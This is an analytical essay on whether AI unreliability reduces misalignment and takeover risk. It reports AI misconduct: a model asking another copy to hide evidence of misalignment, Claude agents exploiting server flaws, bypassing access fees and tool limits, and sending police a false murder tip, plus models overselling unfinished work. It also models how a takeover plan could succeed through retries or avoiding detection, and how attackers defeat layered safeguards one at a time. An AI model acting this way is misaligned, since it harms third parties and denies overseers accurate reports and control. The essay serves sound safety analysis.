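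Sol misbehaved openly, which partly reassured METR. OpenAI's monitoring had caught incidents inside the company, including attempts to have another copy of the model conceal evidence of misalignment, and METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would also notice something worse. The inference is limited because OpenAI can't report incidents its monitoring missed. METR similarly says that if later models show far less of this behavior, they may have stopped misbehaving or learned to avoid detection, and that a test before release can't establish which.

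### A false tip to the police

Investigators often have much less information than METR had. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) described actions that Claude models had taken on real websites, some run by US government agencies. The models had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of a web-fetching tool. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact.

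Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, had the job of inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder, wrote in a Philadelphia police form that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, and submitted the form. The page contained no description of a suspect. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

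These facts make an attack very unlikely. The software picked the page at random, the page was a genuine police site, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone had planted instructions there. The facts also rule out one failure of skill, an inability to use the form, since the model found it, filled it in plausibly and sent it. The model left the name and contact fields empty, in keeping with the ban on entering personal data.

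They don't show how likely the model was to do this. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic's report doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed, or the share of runs in which such behavior appeared. A model that sends false tips in one run out of a hundred has a serious fault, but one that does so once in ten million runs may never do it again. Anthropic's earlier search for severe incidents covered about 481 million transcripts, enough for a behavior that appears once in a million runs to turn up about 480 times. AISI's count of nine runs out of 43 is much more informative about Mythos 5 than the tip is about Haiku 4.5.

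The unfamiliar setting is the most plausible cause. Sample text in a form probably has no consequences in most of a model's practice with web pages, and Haiku may have treated a live police form the same way. Anthropic similarly says that Claude seems to have been producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone, though it says further analysis may change its view. A gap in the instructions also contributed, but most people would know without a rule that they shouldn't invent evidence in a murder case.

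Anthropic explains most of the October cases as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. This explanation fits the tip less well than the other cases, because nothing was blocking Haiku. Claude Mythos Preview, for instance, couldn't reach a university's scientific tool. It found a script on the university's server that would return any file, used it to copy the script's own code, found a flaw in that code and ran commands on the server. Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. Both cases took considerable skill and served the assigned task, so they look like failures of aim, but only in the sense that the models gave too little weight to other people's restrictions. They aren't evidence of any goal beyond finishing the task.

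The tip did little harm, partly because a safeguard outside the model stopped it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Anthropic found the tip 72 days after Haiku sent it, and the police criticized the company for the delay. If the tip had reached detectives, they could have spent many hours on it in that time.

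Anthropic says that its new tooling blocked all the cases it described when tested on them. That helps prevent repeats, but as with KataGo's defenses, success against known cases is weak evidence about new ones. The result also doesn't explain why Haiku sent the tip. To test that more directly, researchers could run the same task a few thousand times on an offline copy of the police page, then run it again with an added line stating that every submission goes to a detective. If the false tips stopped, Haiku had probably misunderstood what the form did. If they continued, it knew and sent them anyway.

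## Which kind of brittleness sceptics and proponents rely on

An exchange under the April 2026 post by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research was also mainly about whether a model lacked the skill to do better or was aiming at something else. Greenblatt had described models that skip the hard parts of a job and report it as finished. He expects this to be especially damaging to AI safety research, where even experts struggle to check results. A commenter took reassurance from the same behaviour, arguing that a plan to take control of the world away from people would also involve a lot of work that is hard to check, so the same sloppiness should make it fail.

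Greenblatt answered that whether sloppiness would spoil the models' plans depends on its cause. If models are sloppy because they lack skill, their plans will suffer. If they could do a good job but are trying to do something else, such as look successful, they may do it well once they want the result. He places today's models somewhere in between. He also had far more capable systems in mind, ones that could run all the factories and research behind a robot army much stronger than the militaries of early 2026. Such AIs might build the army well and still do poor safety research, because people can check whether a robot army works but can't easily check a theory of how to align an AI much cleverer than they are.

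The commenter replied that such systems may never arrive while AIs remain sloppy at work that is hard to check. Equipping an army, for example, involves many decisions that no test can settle, and other AIs might try to cheat the buyer. The commenter compared this to Elizabeth Holmes, who deceived people about her company's blood tests for years but still failed because the product never worked. Developers will have to fix the sloppiness before they can build AIs that excel at hard-to-check work.

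None of the four kinds of brittleness quite fits Greenblatt's evidence, since he thinks a model that oversells its work is doing what training rewarded. The commenter's conclusion depends on a distribution-shift failure, a lack of skill that would persist when an AI works for itself on unfamiliar problems. Two of Greenblatt's observations help connect his evidence to this conclusion. If the habit of overselling is mostly reflex, an AI may not drop it just because the project is its own. And since misleading reports can fool other copies of the same model, conspiring copies would probably mislead one another.

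METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, gives the commenter some support, since models lagged on tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America reports MIT Technology Review's explanation that reinforcement learning works well where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but is hard to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. The gap therefore has a known cause and could last. But the commenter gives no reason to think it will last indefinitely, and newer models have begun to improve on these tasks too.

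Greenblatt expects companies to fix the sloppiness that is easy to notice and measure, but doubts that commercial pressure will fix the rest. If he is right, AIs would become dependable at work whose results show whether it succeeded, such as breaking into a server or running a factory, but remain poor at conceptual research. The dispute then depends on how much of a takeover consists of the first kind of work, which neither side tried to estimate. Sloppiness also adds risk because safety researchers need a more capable model to get the same amount of help from a sloppier one, and more capable models are more dangerous.

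### Unreliable systems and important jobs

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use unreliability differently. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they accept that AI capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely. They are reassured by the way organisations adopt technology, because an AI has to perform reliably in minor jobs before anyone gives it a major one, and a system with dangerous tendencies would fail along the way. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible took the order so literally that it ignored traffic laws or stole, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

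Much of their evidence concerns distribution shift. One example is the software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. During testing, one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which nobody knows yet when a prediction would be useful.

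Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion about dangerous systems, however, holds only if behaviour in minor jobs predicts behaviour in major ones. Early tests of Epic's tool predicted badly, and hospitals were already using it when its failure came to light. Gradual adoption would catch a literal-minded robot, which misbehaves even in minor jobs, but not a system that starts misbehaving only when its powers grow, or one that behaves well whenever it recognises a test. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can inspect a system's internals and use other AIs to detect it. They may be right, but safety would then depend on those detection methods working rather than on organisations being cautious.

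That caution also varies by field. Narayanan and Kapoor show that among makers of driverless cars, the companies with poor safety records mostly lost out. But coding agents had enough access to delete a production database, and Claude models in hacking exercises had enough to attack real companies, before either had been shown to be reliable enough for that access. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis. Their argument is strongest in medicine and aviation, where regulators can stop a deployment, and weaker in AI companies that test their newest agents internally.

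They also predict that agents trained to pursue a single goal over a long period will be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper* (2026), estimate that high-stakes autonomous work requires 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach it. They concede that agents would become fully reliable in three years if the recent trend continued in a straight line, but they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be as hard as the one before. However, an agent that is too unreliable to sell can still be dangerous. A hospital needs 99.9% accuracy because it bears the consequences of every failure, but a criminal who sends a hacking agent against a thousand companies may be satisfied if 1% of the attacks succeed.

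### Must a long plan fail?

The argument from error compounding is that mistakes build up over a long task, and a seriously harmful plan is a long task, so the plan will fail. Yann LeCun made an early, related claim about token-by-token errors. *On Economics of A(S)I Agents*, a forum essay from February 2026, works out a careful version of the argument with the Weibull curve. It assumes that agents have a 50% horizon of 5 hours, that the horizon doubles every seven months, and that $k$ is 0.7. On these assumptions, a plan that would take a person a month of work (160 hours) would not have even odds of success until January 2029.

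Here the evidence and the conclusion concern the same kind of brittleness, but the conclusion also depends on how long the harmful plan must be, whether anyone can retry it, and how fast horizons grow.

Some harms, such as publishing stolen medical records, take a single step. A takeover would need a long course of action, but not necessarily one unbroken run. When the horizon is 40 hours, the essay's curve gives an agent a 16% chance of completing a 160-hour plan. If four fresh agents each do a 40-hour quarter, each succeeds half the time and all four succeed only 6% of the time. On such grounds, the essay argues that dividing a plan among agents is always worse than letting one agent retry it. But dividing the plan can work better if the agents can tell when a quarter has failed and redo it, and if the failure leaves the rest of the plan intact. With up to five tries per quarter, they complete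 the plan 88% of the time, compared with 58% for five tries at the whole plan, which take at least as much work.

Retrying the whole plan can also be enough. The essay itself calculates that a 16% chance per try becomes 83% after ten tries. This assumes that a failed try costs the agent nothing. Let $s$ be the chance that a try succeeds, and $d$ the chance that a failed try leads people to discover the plan and end it. With unlimited tries, the chance of eventual success is

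$$\frac{s}{s + d(1-s)}.$$

| Chance that a failed try ends the plan | Chance of eventual success when $s$ = 16% |
|---|---|
| 100% | 16% |
| 50% | 28% |
| 10% | 66% |
| 1% | 95% |

Compounding errors therefore protect people mainly when they notice failed attempts. Noticing is central to the sceptical case in *The bullseye framework* (2023), where the forum writer titotal argues that an AI that wants to take over but can't will try, fail and alert everyone. Governments and companies will then monitor AIs more closely and spend more on safety, making the next attempt harder. titotal expects AIs to be especially bad at conquering the world because nobody builds them for it, which is a claim about distribution shift.

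One reader objected that developers do train AIs in strategic planning, cybersecurity and running large organisations, which make up much of what a takeover would require. This objection has grown stronger since 2023, because hacking exercises are now a routine part of developing a model. Another reader said that if one AI fails to end the world, people will build a more capable one. titotal replied that the failed attempt would be a warning that changes what happens next. Small warnings have had some effect, as when Anthropic cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations after Claude took unintended actions on real websites. But the models in those incidents made little effort to hide, and an AI that expects to fail has a reason to wait. titotal thinks some would act early anyway, because a stronger AI with different goals might otherwise overtake them.

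The essay's dates already look too late. In January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this already felt much too conservative, because METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months from 12 hours in February, it reaches 160 hours around May 2027, 20 months before the essay's date. METR's margin of error for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which would put the date anywhere between mid-2026 and autumn 2027. All these dates apply to tasks that a program can mark, and agents perform much worse on real work.

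Limited capability can still be a good reason to feel reassured about a particular model. METR's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report* judged that OpenAI's late-2025 model was a low-risk step up from its predecessor for two threats: automating AI research, and copying itself and surviving on its own. The model's horizon was 2 hours and 42 minutes, in line with the existing trend. Such a judgment goes out of date quickly, however. About three months later, the best measured horizon was more than four times as long.

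Risk may also grow faster than the horizon. In Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, Greenblatt points out that people give today's AIs limited powers and check their work because the AIs aren't good enough to do without this. As AIs improve, they will be able to do more harm with the same access, and people will also give them more access and check them less. Greenblatt's very uncertain guess is that, if companies make no special effort against hidden misalignment, the risk is as bad as a 0.25% chance of takeover for AIs that triple the speed of AI research, about 5% for AIs that speed it up tenfold, and 25% for AIs that can automate it completely.

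### From jailbreaks to ordinary use

Some proponents of AI risk arguments start from the failures of safety training. They reason that because people can jailbreak nearly every model, the training has only covered up bad aims, which will emerge in ordinary use. This doesn't follow, because jailbreaks are evidence of adversarial fragility, and the conclusion is about how models behave when nobody is attacking them.

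Narayanan and Kapoor's account of misuse gives another reason to reject this step. A fraudster can ask a model for a persuasive e-mail without revealing what it is for. The model can't distinguish marketing from fraud, so even a model with excellent aims would write it. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that refusals will always be a brittle defense against misuse, but they don't infer that the model itself is hostile. They argue that the main defenses should be elsewhere, such as in e-mail filters and browsers.

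Proponents have better evidence than jailbreaks for misalignment in ordinary use. The models that misreported their work to Greenblatt were not under attack, and neither was GPT-6 Astra when it went after outside targets in AISI's hacking exercise. Jailbreaks do support a more modest conclusion. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), the philosopher Leonard Dung and the computer scientist Florian Mai cite them as evidence that known alignment methods are not completely trustworthy. A method that fails against determined attackers should not be the only safeguard against them.

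### Techniques that mostly work

The forum post *AI demands unprecedented reliability* sets a much higher standard, arguing that AI must be more reliable than any earlier technology has been. It assumes that people will come to depend on AI for medicine, electricity, defense and much else, that AI systems will depend on one another, and that these systems will sooner or later meet every kind of situation. It concludes that "if your technique mostly works, it will surely fail".

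The premises combine distribution shift with sheer volume, and they do support the prediction that failures will occur. To reach catastrophe, the argument also needs failures that nobody can contain. Suppose AI systems make $N$ important decisions a year, a share $p$ of them go wrong, and a share $q$ of those failures are catastrophic. The expected number of catastrophes a year is

$$N p q.$$

If AI systems make a billion decisions a year, with a one-in-a-million chance of failure per decision ($p$) and a one-in-a-thousand chance that a failure is catastrophic ($q$), we should expect one catastrophe a year on average. Cutting $p$ to one in a billion would reduce this to one every thousand years, but so would cutting $q$ to one in a million, which people overlook when they demand near-perfect reliability and consider only $p$.

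One reader of the post estimated that driverless cars handle road hazards with about "six nines", or 99.9999%, reliability, and concluded that neural networks can become that dependable with enough work. The same reader added that a failure there would kill a few people, not billions. Another reader described how some nuclear reactors are built for the case where every cooling system fails and the core melts through. Channels in the concrete floor divide the molten fuel into amounts too small to sustain a chain reaction. This reader argued that we should likewise assume AI containment will fail at some point and have a simple fallback ready.

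There is no such floor for an AI that has become more powerful than everyone who might stop it, and the post's demand is reasonable in that case. The post's example of the Irish potato blight, in which the potatoes failed all at once, also points to a danger that the expected number of catastrophes can hide. If a fault that most AI systems share causes a thousand failures on a single day, it may overwhelm fallbacks that could easily handle three a day.

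### What tests can show about a superintelligence

*The Problem* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is about AI that far surpasses people in every ability. It argues that training leaves a system with goals that were merely correlated with reward during training, and that these goals are "brittle in the face of increasing intelligence". Its analogy is the human taste for sugar and fat, which led people to nutritious food until they invented junk food. The essay also argues that tests can't settle whether an AI's goals are the right ones, because a situation where the AI has no real chance to take over is fundamentally different from one where it does. Similarly, watching a candidate for high office play a board game wouldn't show whether the candidate would abuse power. And since developers can't learn from a mistake that kills everyone, their method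 has to work on the first critical try.

This argument's premises and conclusion involve the same kind of brittleness, a distribution-shift failure of aim. No test can safely reproduce the shift. MIRI is therefore right that present training and testing give little assurance about a superintelligence's goals.

MIRI's research leaders go further and put the chance of human extinction at upward of 90% unless governments intervene. A lack of assurance can't establish that, because a system that hasn't been shown to be safe may still be safe. They also rely on the premise that most goals a superintelligence might have would be fatal to people. titotal objects that developers don't pick an AI at random from all possible ones, but select for the behavior they want throughout its development. Millidge disagrees with Soares and Yudkowsky about how far the effects of that selection carry over, and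 the evidence so far doesn't settle the question for superintelligent systems.

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* takes a position in between. It puts the chance that pre-training alone produces a coherent misaligned model at 1% to 5%, down from an earlier estimate of 5% to 10%. It sees a greater risk in later training on tasks long enough that gaining resources and power helps a model succeed. Developers can investigate part of this risk now by comparing models before and after such training.

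Critics of *The Problem* also questioned whether there will be only one try. If AIs about as able as people exist for several years before superintelligence, researchers could study how misalignment arises in them and put them to work on safety. One critic thought that three years of this would make a takeover look about three times less likely. A defender of the essay compared the situation to raising a dragon. Whatever the owner learns from the small dragon has to work the first time on the grown one, which can burn down the city, whether the dragon takes a day or ten years to grow. The critics' argument is stronger for faults that grow along with the AI, since people would notice them early, but the defender's is stronger for faults that appear only once an AI has a real opportunity to take over.

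MIRI's case also depends on the AI's skills holding up in the new situation. The essay compares a superintelligence to Stockfish, a chess program that no human can beat. But KataGo was just as far beyond human players at Go, and it lost to a simple trick once someone had searched for one. MIRI answers that a superintelligence with such weaknesses could try many ways of taking over at once and would need only one to work. If ten approaches each have a 10% chance and are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one works. If all ten depend on the same thing, such as staying unnoticed, the chance may be little more than 10%.

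### Three layers that each fail 10% of the time

People who stack up safeguards face the same question about independence. Engineers call this approach defense in depth, and it means having several protections so that one still works when another fails. Suppose a company protects itself against an agent's mistakes with safety training, a monitor that reads the agent's actions, and a filter on dangerous commands. In situations where the agent could do serious harm, each layer fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is

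$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001,$$

or one in a thousand. If all three always fail in the same situations, the chance is 10%, and two of the layers add nothing. Dung and Mai make the same comparison with ten layers, where the combined failure rate is either one in ten billion or one in ten.

Real safeguards probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose a shared weakness defeats every layer in a share $c$ of situations, and the layers otherwise fail independently, at whatever rate keeps each one's total at 10%. All three then fail with probability

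$$c + (1-c)\left(\frac{0.1-c}{1-c}\right)^3.$$

| Situations with a shared weakness | All three layers fail | All four fail, if the company adds another |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

If the layers share a weakness in only 1% of situations, a complete failure becomes about eleven times as likely, and adding a fourth layer with the same weakness hardly helps. The company would do better to look for that weakness.

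How likely the layers are to fail together depends on the kind of brittleness. Run-to-run variation is the most favorable case, because each layer makes its own random draws. Distribution shift is less favorable if the layers learned from similar data or read the same evidence, as the monitor did when it accepted Claude Mythos 5's reasoning about a simulated internet.

Attackers can do worse damage if they can see which layer blocked each attempt and can combine tricks that beat different layers. An attacker who has to beat all three layers by luck in the same attempt needs 1,000 attempts on average. Finding a trick for each layer separately takes about 10 attempts per layer, or about 30 in all. Each layer then adds about 10 attempts, when the company expected it to multiply the number of attempts by 10.

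Dung and Mai examined seven alignment techniques and asked which might fail under each of seven adverse conditions, such as a sudden jump in capabilities or deception that emerges early in training. The techniques that companies can adopt most cheaply, including training on human or AI ratings, shared almost all their weaknesses because they rely on the same basic training process. Six of the seven techniques were vulnerable if models generalize from alignment training in dangerous ways. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge, with methods that alter a model's internal representations.

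They reached these judgments by reasoning rather than experiment, and call the analysis exploratory. The analysis is a good reason to doubt that several similar training methods will multiply each other's protection, but it does not estimate $c$ for any real system. They also left out monitoring and safety evaluations, which they consider promising additions because they work so differently from training. A delay on outgoing messages or a lock on a database would differ from training even more, since neither depends on a neural network's judgment.

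### One network, one training process

The best argument for the symmetry claim is that the same network, shaped by the same training process, writes both a model's code and its refusals. If networks trained in this way are brittle, everything they do should be brittle. MIRI accepts something close to the premise. *The Problem* holds that the same machinery that makes a superintelligence work could make it dangerous, and that it would have no special circuits for bad behavior that developers could find and remove.

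Skills and safety behaviors share many causes of failure because they depend on the same network. Both depend on random draws, both get worse when a long run fills the context window, and both require the model to recognize its situation. In Anthropic's "Hot Mess" study, answers to both coding and safety questions were less consistent when the reasoning was longer. Anyone who thinks neural networks are unreliable by nature should therefore expect their safety behaviors to be somewhat unreliable too. Improvements in memory or consistency will probably help both skills and safety behaviors.

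Skills and safety behaviors need not fail equally often just because they share a network. One network can write fluent French and poor Welsh because its training data contained much more French. Skills and safety behaviors are also trained differently. Dung and Mai note that a model usually learns most of its capabilities in pre-training, before alignment training begins. Further training can also remove a model's refusals while preserving most of its skills, which would be impossible if sharing a network tied the two together.

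A model's skill and its restraint may fail on different inputs, even if they fail equally often. If each fails on 10% of inputs, the overlap could be anywhere from zero to the full 10%. The sceptic needs an overlap close to 10%, so that when restraint fails, skill almost always fails too. Jailbreakers look for inputs where restraint fails but skill doesn't, and they keep finding them.

When safety and skill depend on the same machinery, improving the skill can even make safety worse. Anthropic attributes most of Claude's October incidents to persistence, which also makes Claude good at fixing programs, so in those cases restraint failed because the skill was working. Developers can separate skill from restraint to some extent, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. But Astra's training penalised unauthorised actions, so its better record is not evidence that greater skill alone would have produced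 the restraint.
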